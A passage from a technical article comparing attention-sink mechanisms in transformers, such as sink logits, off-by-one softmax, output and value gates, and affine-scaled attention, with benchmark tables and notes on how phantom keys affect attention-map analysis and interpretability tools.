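Almost all of the average gain at 350 million parameters comes from seed 1. Two other models with sink logits, which also had gates on their value vectors, did unusually well with the same seed, so the gain is probably not a fluke of a single run. But three seeds are too few to tell how often such a large gain occurs. If the spread between seeds stayed the same, distinguishing a gain of 0.005 nats from zero would take about 34 pairs of runs. Each run at this size took between 29 and 47 hours on Wang's single graphics processor.

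Comparisons across hardware are even less reliable. Zhao and colleagues retrained their standard 1.2-billion-parameter model on another type of processor, with the same code and order of training text. The validation loss differed by 0.015 nats, more than the sink logit's average gain at every size above 10 million parameters. The average task score differed by only 0.01 percentage points.

### More discarded attention without a larger gain

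In Wang's models, the phantom mass rose with model size, from 12% at 10 million parameters to 27% at 50 million, 31% at 124 million and 54% at 350 million. The measured benefit of the sink logit fell between 10 and 50 million parameters and showed no clear trend after that, although it might be expected to grow if heads in larger models need to discard more attention.

Wang argues that a built-in no-op helps larger models less because larger standard models are already better at imitating one. The standard 124-million-parameter model put 6% of its attention on the first token, whose value vector was 0.42 times as long as those of later tokens. At 350 million parameters, the first token received 11% of the attention, and its value vector was 0.36 times as long as those of later tokens.

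An 11% share for the first token is still far below the 53% that the phantom key absorbed in the matching model. Another of Wang's measurements helps explain the difference. The quarter of tokens with the shortest value vectors in each head received 46% of the attention in the standard 350-million-parameter model, but only 13% in the model with a sink logit. The standard model may therefore have put much of its unneeded attention on many tokens that contribute little.

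The phantom mass is also an imperfect measure of how much a model needs no-ops. If a head discarded half of its attention for every query, doubling the weights of the output matrix would cancel the effect. The phantom key makes a difference only when the discarded share varies between queries, and an average does not show that variation.

The largest models also trained for about 30 times as many steps as the smallest, so their sink logits had more time to change. The results do not separate the effect of size from that of longer training. The smallest model processed shorter texts, 512 tokens instead of 1,024, but if the logits were the same, shorter texts would have raised its phantom mass, not lowered it.

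### A gate on the output

A sink logit's effect depends on the query only through the attention logits, whereas several alternatives compute a separate scale from the token's vector. Qiu and colleagues multiply the head's output *o* by a sigmoid gate:

$$o_i' = \sigma(x_i W) \odot o_i$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is the normalised vector of the query token, *W* is a learned matrix, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. The best version has a separate gate for each coordinate of each head's output, whereas the gate that Bondarenko and colleagues tested had one value per head and token.

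Qiu and colleagues compared many variants in a 15-billion-parameter model that uses 2.5 billion parameters per token. They trained each variant on 400 billion tokens.

| Version | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 6.026 | |
| 16 extra query heads per layer | 5.953 | −1.2% |
| Gate for each coordinate | 5.761 | −4.4% |
| Gate for each head | 5.792 | −3.9% |
| Gate for each coordinate, between 0.5 and 1 | 5.900 | −2.1% |
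| Gate for each coordinate, the same for every token | 5.917 | −1.8% |
| Normalisation of each head's output, no gate | 5.847 | −3.0% |

The extra query heads add as many parameters as the coordinate-wise gate, so the gate's advantage does not come only from added parameters. Gates limited to between 0.5 and 1, which cannot bring a head's output close to zero, gave less than half of the full improvement. This suggests that the ability to output almost nothing matters.

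The last row is evidence against that interpretation. Normalisation makes a no-op harder by rescaling each head's output to a standard size, but it still achieved about two-thirds of the gate's improvement. In standard attention, the value and output matrices act in succession, so they are equivalent to a single matrix of limited rank. Qiu and colleagues suggest that putting a gate or normalisation between them also helps by letting the head compute more complex functions. A sink logit also scales the output between the two matrices, but with only one number per head and query.

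The gain depends on the training setup. In 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate lowered perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130, or 0.8%. In a deeper model of the same size, trained on 1 trillion tokens, it lowered perplexity from 7.363 to 7.101, or 3.6%. The researchers narrowed the feed-forward networks in these tests to keep the number of parameters equal.

The gate also allowed higher learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.008, the deeper standard model diverged, while the gated one reached a perplexity of 7.078. So if researchers tune the learning rate separately for each model, part of the gate's advantage can come from more stable training.

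These comparisons include no model with a sink logit or off-by-one softmax. StepFun's comparison, described earlier, favoured a gate over a learned sink. Zhao and colleagues tested a 1.2-billion-parameter model that combined a gate for each head with normalised queries and keys. Its average task score was 48.6%, compared with 48.3% for the standard model and 48.8% with normalisation alone. Adding the gate to normalisation therefore did not improve the average score in that test.

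### A gate on each value vector

A gate can also act on the tokens that a head reads. Bu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers*, multiply each value vector by a gate computed from that same vector:

$$o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, g_j\, v_j \qquad g_j = \sigma(w \cdot v_j)$$

where *w* is a learned vector. They designed this gate to interrupt a feedback loop in training. In standard attention, the gradient of the loss *L* with respect to a value vector is

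$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \sum_i \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_i}$$

If a head should output nothing and gives one token nearly all of its attention, that token's value vector also receives nearly all of the pressure to shrink. As the vector shrinks, unneeded attention to the token has less effect on the output, so the head attends to it even more. This would explain how the value vectors of sinks become small, which Su and colleagues saw as a gap in the no-op account. With a gate, the model can reduce the token's contribution without shrinking its value vector, and a closed gate also blocks the gradient to that vector.

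In OPT-125M, Bu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 15.95 with standard attention, 15.92 with a learnable sink and 15.49 with the value gate, which is 2.7% lower than with the learnable sink. In BERT, all versions had a perplexity of 4.52 or 4.53. Bu and colleagues describe the learnable sink as a dedicated token but cite gpt-oss, which uses a sink logit, as an example, so it is unclear whether their learnable sink is equivalent to a sink logit.

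The learnable sink made a much larger difference after 8-bit quantization. The standard OPT model's perplexity rose to 43.8, compared with 17.3 for the model with the sink and 16.4 for the one with the value gate. A change that barely affects full-precision perplexity can therefore still improve a quantized model.

Wang tested the same form of value gate alone and together with a sink logit. The table shows the improvement over the standard model in nats.

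| Parameters | Sink logit | Value gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10M | 0.0185 | 0.0113 | 0.0221 |
| 50M | 0.0068 | 0.0094 | 0.0133 |
| 124M | 0.0052 | 0.0091 | 0.0106 |
| 350M | 0.0103 | not tested | 0.0193 |

The value gate alone did worse than the sink logit at the smallest size and slightly better at the next two. At 124 million parameters, its loss was lower by 0.0039 nats, or 0.4% in perplexity, with a standard error of 0.0030 nats. This perplexity difference is much smaller than the 2.7% that Bu and colleagues found in a model of similar size. Adding the value gate to a sink logit lowered the loss with every seed at every size, by 0.0036 to 0.0089 nats on average.

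A gate and a phantom key can both reduce a head's total attention weight, but a gate can also change the tokens' relative weights. Suppose a head gives 0.9 of its attention to a comma whose gate is 0.1, and 0.1 to a noun whose gate is 0.9. Both tokens then have an effective weight of 0.09, for a total of 0.18. A phantom key could reduce the total by the same amount, but the comma's weight would still be nine times the noun's.

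Wang calls the first effect "abstention" and the removal of unwanted content "noise filtering". In Wang's account, almost all of the gain from a value gate comes from abstention in the smallest models, but by 350 million parameters filtering contributes about half of the combined gain. The split is approximate because Wang counts any gain from adding the gate on top of a sink logit as filtering, even if some of it comes from a further reduction in total weight.

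In a control experiment, Wang applied a similar gate to the attention weights and rescaled them to sum to one. The gate stayed almost fully open, and the loss did not measurably improve. The gate therefore helped only when it could reduce the total attention weight, not just shift attention between tokens.

### Affine-scaled attention

Bae and colleagues rescale the softmax weights and add the same amount to each of them:

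$$\text{weight}_{ij} = a_i\,\text{softmax}(s_i)_j + \frac{\bar{a} - a_i}{N}$$

The model computes the scale *a*<sub>i</sub>, which lies between 0 and 1, from the query token's vector. *N* is the number of keys, and *ā* is a running average of the scale during training.

If *N* counts only the tokens that the query can read, the weights always add up to *ā*. A head with a scale of zero then spreads this total evenly over those tokens, so it outputs a plain average of their value vectors instead of nothing. Bae and colleagues report totals that vary between queries, which is possible if *N* also includes later tokens that the query cannot read.

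They trained models of three sizes on 20 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, using larger published models as teachers. They compared standard attention, a sink logit like the one in gpt-oss, and affine scaling. At two of the sizes, they also tested the output gate of Qiu and colleagues. Each cell gives the perplexity on C4, a broader collection of web text, followed by the average accuracy on six tasks.

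| Attention | 0.5B | 1B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.7 / 50.6% | 61.9 / 56.7% | 44.9 / 60.8% |
| Sink logit | 81.5 / 50.8% | 68.3 / 56.7% | 48.5 / 61.6% |
| Affine scaling | 70.6 / 51.3% | 58.9 / 57.2% | 40.8 / 62.4% |
| Output gate | not tested | 56.6 / 57.1% | 44.6 / 61.6% |

Affine scaling was 0.5 to 0.8 points more accurate than the sink logit, and its C4 perplexity was 13% to 16% lower. At 3 billion parameters, the output gate and the sink logit had the same accuracy, although the gate added 264 million parameters and the sink logit added almost none. The table gives one result per cell and no measure of variation between seeds, so differences of half a point may be due to chance.

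### When perplexity and accuracy disagree

The sink logit raised perplexity on C4 by 8% to 14% in these models, but accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly. Training loss was within 0.01 of the standard model's at every size, so a model with a sink logit may do worse on text that differs from its training data. In Wang's results, however, the sink logit lowered perplexity on Wikipedia articles from 58.1 to 57.0 at 124 million parameters, a larger relative gain than on the FineWeb-Edu validation text.

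The 0.8-point accuracy gain at 3 billion parameters is also uncertain. It comes almost entirely from WinoGrande (2.2 points) and ARC-Challenge (1.8 points). When Zhao and colleagues retrained their standard model on different hardware, its WinoGrande score changed by 2.1 points and its BoolQ score by 2.9, though an average over many tasks is much more stable than any single score. In Wang's 124-million-parameter models, the sink logit changed accuracy on LAMBADA from 18.2% to 17.9% and on HellaSwag from 32.3% to 32.5%, both within the variation between seeds.

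Perplexity and accuracy disagreed most with sigmoid attention, where accuracy fell by 16 points, as described earlier. Validation loss rose by only 2.4%, but that is 0.058 nats, which raises perplexity by 6%. This is several times the largest effect of a sink logit in Wang's study, though the drop in accuracy was still disproportionately large.

LAMBADA accuracy fell from 42% to almost zero in that test. The task requires a model to pick out a particular word from earlier in the passage, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that sigmoid attention was too spread out to do this. Off-by-one softmax and sink logits are less likely to have this problem, because they preserve the ratios between tokens' attention weights, so one strong match can still take nearly all of the attention. Clipped softmax also keeps strong matches, but BERT with clipped softmax lost accuracy after fine-tuning.

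Some differences appear only on texts longer than those used in training. Qiu and colleagues extended their 1.7-billion-parameter models to 32,000 tokens and tested them on RULER, a benchmark for long texts. The standard model scored 79.5 and the gated one 79.8. The researchers then extended both models to 128,000 tokens without further training, by adjusting how the models encode position. The standard model's score fell to 31.7 and the gated model's to 58.8. The researchers suggest that the standard model's attention sinks do not adapt well to the new position encoding. They did not test whether a phantom key has the same advantage.

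### The largest matched comparisons

A matched comparison trains two models that differ only in the softmax. Most published comparisons use small models, but developers may have run unpublished ones with larger models. The table lists the largest comparison of models trained from scratch for each change in the studies covered so far.

| Change | Model | Standard | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
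| Clipped softmax | BERT-large, 335M (Liao and Monz) | Perplexity 4.84 | Perplexity 4.59 |
| Off-by-one softmax | Causal model, 160M (Xiao and colleagues) | Perplexity 18.05 | Perplexity 18.01 |
| Sink logit, full attention | Causal model, 3B (Bae and colleagues) | Accuracy 60.8% | Accuracy 61.6% |
| Sink logit, mostly windowed attention | Causal model, 32B (Xiaomi) | Accuracy 41.2% | Accuracy 43.1% |

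Rybakov and colleagues ran a larger test of clipped softmax, but they measured only whether training diverged. Zhao and colleagues also worked at a larger scale, training a 3-billion-parameter model, but they used a slightly different function.

Huawei's 1.4-billion-parameter GPT-2 used a different optimiser as well as off-by-one softmax. Luo and colleagues tested both functions in larger models, but did not train those models from scratch.

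## What changes for someone reading the model's attention

With ordinary softmax, a large weight on the first token can mean either that a head is using that token's content or that it is doing nothing. A phantom key records the unused weight separately, which makes attention maps easier to interpret, but tools that assume every row of weights sums to one can give misleading results. A phantom key can replace only sinks that contribute nothing to the output, and some sinks in vision transformers add a substantial vector to every token. OpenAI reports that learned sink logits gave cleaner circuits in small models, but no published study appears to have tested whether they make a large model easier to analyse.

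### One row of weights

Suppose a head reads three tokens: the first token of the text, a noun with the value vector (1, 0) and a verb with the value vector (0, 1). The table compares three versions of this head.

| Head | Phantom key | First token | Noun | Verb | First token's value vector | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax, nearly idle | none | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | (0.05, 0.05) | (0.19, 0.09) |
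| Ordinary softmax, reading the first token | none | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.63, 0.69) |
| Sink logit of 2.71 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.18, 0.09) |

The first two heads have identical attention maps, but the second head's output is more than four times as long, a difference visible only in the value vectors. The third head outputs almost the same vector as the first, but its weights show the 75% of attention it discards separately from the 5% it gives to the first token.

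In a row with a phantom key, the weights on real tokens therefore show how active the head is through their sum, which is 0.25 here. Dividing each weight by this sum gives 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20, the weights that ordinary softmax would give the same three logits.

The phantom mass may not capture all of a no-op, because real tokens with short value vectors can also absorb attention. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* notes that the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can still receive substantial attention despite the sink logit. It suggests finding tokens with a high attention weight and a short value vector, and adding their weights to the phantom mass. Weighting attention by the length of the value vectors, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for BERT, is therefore still useful.

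With clipped softmax, a weight of zero means that the token contributes nothing to the head's output. The amount by which the weights fall short of 1 does not measure how idle the head is, because clipping also removes weight from heads that spread their attention over many tokens. Clipping also changes the ratios between weights, which off-by-one softmax and sink logits preserve. With γ = −0.03, softmax weights of 0.10 and 0.05 become 0.073 and 0.0215, so their ratio rises from 2 to 3.4.

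### Tools that expect a total of one

Hugging Face's gpt-oss code returns rows of attention weights that sum to less than one, so a tool that rescales each row to sum to one will overstate the head's output. For the third head in the table, the tool would give (0.72, 0.36), four times the actual output.

Entropy, a common measure of how widely a head spreads its attention, also becomes ambiguous. The usual formula gives 0.58 nats for the three visible weights, 0.80 with the phantom key included, and 0.95 after rescaling the visible weights to sum to 1. Only the last two are entropies of a probability distribution. The first of these measures spread across all the keys, including the phantom, while the second measures spread among the visible keys alone.

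Some simplifications that are exact for ordinary softmax fail as well. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, part of a software library for studying the internals of language models, includes a step that moves the biases of the value vectors into the output bias. If *c* is the value bias and π the phantom mass, a head's output is

$$\sum_j \alpha_j (v_j + c) = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j + (1 - \pi)\,c$$

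Moving the bias changes nothing with ordinary softmax, where π is zero, but with a phantom key it adds an extra π*c*. In the windowed layers of gpt-oss-20b, where the phantom mass averages 48%, this excess would be almost half of the bias.

According to *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, TransformerLens also adds a start token to every text by default, even for models trained without one, because heads tend to use the first position as a resting state. A phantom key weakens this reason, but some layers of gpt-oss-20b still attend heavily to the first token, so adding or omitting a start token may affect an analysis.

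Researchers often block a head's attention to a token to see whether the token matters, and a phantom key makes the result easier to interpret. If they block the first token in the nearly idle ordinary head, softmax redistributes that token's 80% of the attention, and the noun and verb get 0.75 and 0.25. The output becomes almost four times as long, although the blocked token contributed almost nothing to it. In the head with a sink logit, the noun and verb rise only to 0.158 and 0.053, because the phantom key still takes most of the attention.

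### Sinks that do nothing and sinks that broadcast

*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of sink that look the same on an attention map. A no-op sink, the familiar kind, has a value vector close to zero. A broadcast sink has a value vector of ordinary length, so every token that attends to it receives nearly the same substantial vector.

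They derive a bound for no-op sinks. If a sink gets at least 1 − ε of the attention, the head's output has a length of at most δ, and no value vector is longer than *V*, the sink's value vector must satisfy

$$\lVert v_{\text{sink}} \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

For example, if the sink gets 95% of the attention, the output is at most 0.02 long, and *V* is 1, then the sink's value vector can be at most 0.074 long.

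A broadcast sink instead gives the tokens the same vector in different amounts, so the matrix of their updates has a rank of about one. Fesser and colleagues first confirmed both patterns in small models trained on artificial tasks. They then measured the sinks in DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer. In the early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. In deeper layers, sinks had ordinary value vectors and updates with a rank of about one.

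When the researchers set a no-op sink's value vector to zero, the final representation of the image barely changed. Blocking attention to that sink was much more disruptive, as in the example above. For broadcast sinks, both changes had a large effect, but replacing the value vector with its average, or with the one from another image, had a much smaller effect than inserting an ordinary value vector. In the heads they tested, these sinks therefore mostly broadcast a vector that hardly depends on the image, much like the nearly fixed vector that idle heads add in LLaMA2-7B.

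A phantom key has a value vector of zero, so it can replace a no-op sink but not a broadcast sink. Fesser and colleagues trained a vision transformer with a gate on the attention output, though they did not test phantom keys. The gate reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 per image to zero, while broadcast sinks rose from 0.09 to 3.80 per image. If a phantom key has a similar effect, sinks could remain common on attention maps, but they would more often contribute to the output. The long value vectors of the first token in some gpt-oss-20b layers are consistent with this.

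Fesser and colleagues also gave the model a separate path for shared information, which adds a weighted average of all tokens to each token. They penalised attention for doing the same. With the gate, the path and penalty reduced broadcast sinks from 3.80 to 0.53 per image and gave the best scores on two image-segmentation tests. Without the gate, they left only 0.04 per image, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 60.2% to 54.9%, so fewer sinks in the attention map do not guarantee a better model.

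Registers, extra learned tokens that some vision transformers include to absorb attention, do not remove either kind of sink. In a version of DINOv2-G with registers, most register sinks had short value vectors, while a smaller group broadcast information to other tokens.

### When the sink is part of the computation

Some attention heads act only when a particular trigger appears. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* gives two examples from earlier research. A head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token. Another, in Llama 2-7B, is active on code but mostly idle on Wikipedia text. Hiding the first token's column to make such a head's attention map clearer would also hide when the head is off.

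The paper's necessity proof uses a simplified version of this behaviour. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens so far except the start token, and it must output zero everywhere else.

In a single layer, a head must put nearly all its attention on the start token at idle positions. If it left a noticeable share on ordinary tokens, the value matrix would have to shrink those tokens' vectors almost to nothing to keep the output near zero. But the head uses the same matrix at the trigger, where computing their average requires the tokens' content.

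The proof also covers other kinds of attention if the weights always sum to at least some fixed positive number and adding a token never increases another token's weight. Clipped softmax with γ = −0.003 and texts of up to 128 tokens meets both conditions, so it still needs a sink for this task. With γ = −0.03, the weights can sum to zero, so the proof no longer applies.

It also does not apply to a phantom key, because the weights on real tokens can become arbitrarily small. A construction that is not in the paper shows that off-by-one softmax can do the task without a sink. In idle positions, the head gives every token a logit of −12, so the weights over 16 tokens sum to about 0.0001. At the trigger, it gives the start token −12 and every other token 12, which produces an almost exact average. Logits of larger magnitude make the error as small as desired.

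The paper's experiments match its theory. One-layer models, and two-layer models with two heads per layer, formed strong sinks with softmax attention and none with ReLU attention.

### Finding idle heads

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* compares attention heads to the experts in a mixture-of-experts model, where a router decides how much each of several sub-networks contributes. A head's implicit gate is one minus the attention it gives to its sink, whether that sink is the first token or a phantom key. The paper's importance score for a head is the average of this gate over many tokens.

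By this measure, a few heads in each layer are active most of the time while many others are almost always idle, a pattern the paper calls head collapse. It appears in LLaMA-3.1-8B (ordinary softmax), gpt-oss-20b (sink logits) and Qwen3-Next-80B (output gates). A phantom key makes idle heads easier to identify but does not prevent heads from being idle.

The paper also trained models from scratch with each kind of attention. Head collapse grew during training in all of them. It came earliest with output gates, which can suppress a head from the start. In models with ordinary softmax, the first token must develop a short value vector before its attention weight can act as a gate.

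The researchers then added a training penalty for uneven use of heads. Each cell below shows the average accuracy on ten tasks, first without the penalty and then with it.

| Parameters | Ordinary softmax | Sink logit | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 39.5% → 40.8% | 40.3% → 41.1% | 40.4% → 41.4% |
| 1B | 42.6% → 43.4% | 43.3% → 43.8% | 42.7% → 44.0% |
| 2B | 45.5% → 46.8% | 46.4% → 46.5% | 46.3% → 47.7% |

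The penalty helped in every case, though by only 0.15 points in the largest model with sink logits. In the 2-billion-parameter models, it also made the active heads vary by dataset, whereas without it the same few heads dominated on every dataset.

A low importance score does not prove that a head is useless. The score ignores the length of the value vectors and the effect of the output matrix, and an average can hide rare but important activity. In the small Softpick model described earlier, heads that were silent for at least 95% of tokens still had a large effect on perplexity.

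The paper also plots queries and keys in two dimensions. With ordinary softmax, queries clustered near the first token's key and far from the other keys. Models with sink logits or gates did not show this separation. The paper argues that these models can therefore match queries to keys more precisely, but a two-dimensional plot omits most of the structure.

### What an active head responds to

Knowing when a head is active does not reveal what it detects. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies what heads detect in a mathematical model simple enough to analyse exactly. Each input is a short sequence of random vectors, one of which also contains a signal built from several hidden features. Each of several heads scores the vectors in its own way, and the average of their outputs should reproduce the vector with the signal.

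All heads first learn the average signal, then diverge and learn the separate features, starting with the strongest. But with both ordinary and off-by-one softmax, each head learns a mixture of features. For example, if two features can each be positive or negative, four heads learn the four combinations of signs. This study's off-by-one softmax has a learned bias for each head, so it is equivalent to a sink logit, apart from an overall scale factor.

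Heads tended to learn single features only with a third function, which the researchers call Bayes-softmax. It normalises across all heads together:

$$\text{weight}_i = \frac{\sum_h e^{s_{hi} + b_h}}{\sum_j \sum_h e^{s_{hj} + b_h}}$$

Here *s*<sub>hi</sub> is head *h*'s score for vector *i*, and *b*<sub>h</sub> is a learned bias. A head with a strong match can therefore reduce the influence of all the other heads.

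Off-by-one softmax does help when the signal can point in either of two opposite directions. A head that detects one direction finds nothing when the signal points the other way, but ordinary softmax still makes it output noise. Sagitova and colleagues prove that with ordinary softmax, the error stays above a fixed level however the heads are trained. With off-by-one softmax, the head that matches the signal can be active while the opposite head is silent, and the error approaches zero as the signal gets stronger. Giving each head a fixed output weight does not solve the problem, because which head should be silent depends on the input.

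The researchers also removed heads from trained models with eight heads and four features. They could remove about four with little loss of performance. When they removed more, performance fell more sharply with off-by-one softmax than with ordinary softmax, which suggests that the remaining heads had more specialised roles.

The comparison was repeated with images of handwritten digits. Each input had five patches, one containing a digit and four containing only noise, and the model had ten heads. With ordinary softmax, each head learned a pattern that mixed several digits, while with Bayes-softmax the heads learned clearly distinct digits. Off-by-one softmax and Bayes-softmax both had lower errors than ordinary softmax.

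These results come from a single attention layer without a residual stream or an output matrix, on a task with only one relevant token. Sagitova and colleagues point out that extra heads are almost harmless in some other theoretical models, so the benefit of silencing them depends on the task.

### Learned sinks in weight-sparse transformers

The most direct evidence about circuits, the small sets of connected parts that carry out particular tasks, comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then removed as much of the model as possible while preserving its performance.

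Some of these models had a learned sink logit in each head. Gao and colleagues report that it led to "cleaner attention circuits" without much effect on the loss. One circuit uses the sink to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A head in layer 2 averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, which gives an estimate of how deeply the list is nested. A head in layer 4 uses this estimate as its query. For a nested list, its logits are far above the sink logit, so the head signals that two brackets are needed. For a flat list, its logits are far below the sink logit, so the head outputs almost nothing.

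The sink logit thus turns a gradual signal into a nearly yes-or-no decision. If the second head reads 100 tokens with equal logits and has a sink logit of 6, the real tokens receive 3% of the attention in total when their logits are −2 and 97% when their logits are 5. With ordinary softmax, each token would get 1% in both cases, so the model would need to use a real token as a sink to get the same effect.

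Understanding the circuit also let the researchers predict its mistakes. An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment could make the model close a flat list with two brackets. A very long nested list diluted the average, so the model closed it with only one. Dense models of similar ability made the second mistake too.

A model can have a simple circuit without sink logits. Gao and colleagues found a compact circuit for closing quotation marks in a model that had none. Their main result is about sparse weights rather than sink logits. Circuits in their sparse models are about 16 times smaller than in dense models with the same loss.

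No published study appears to have compared circuits or sparse-autoencoder features in two large models that differ only in their softmax. Removing the direction of massive activations improved sparse autoencoders in GPT-2, so a softmax that prevents those activations might help in a similar way. The outlier dimensions that remain could still distort comparisons between activation vectors.
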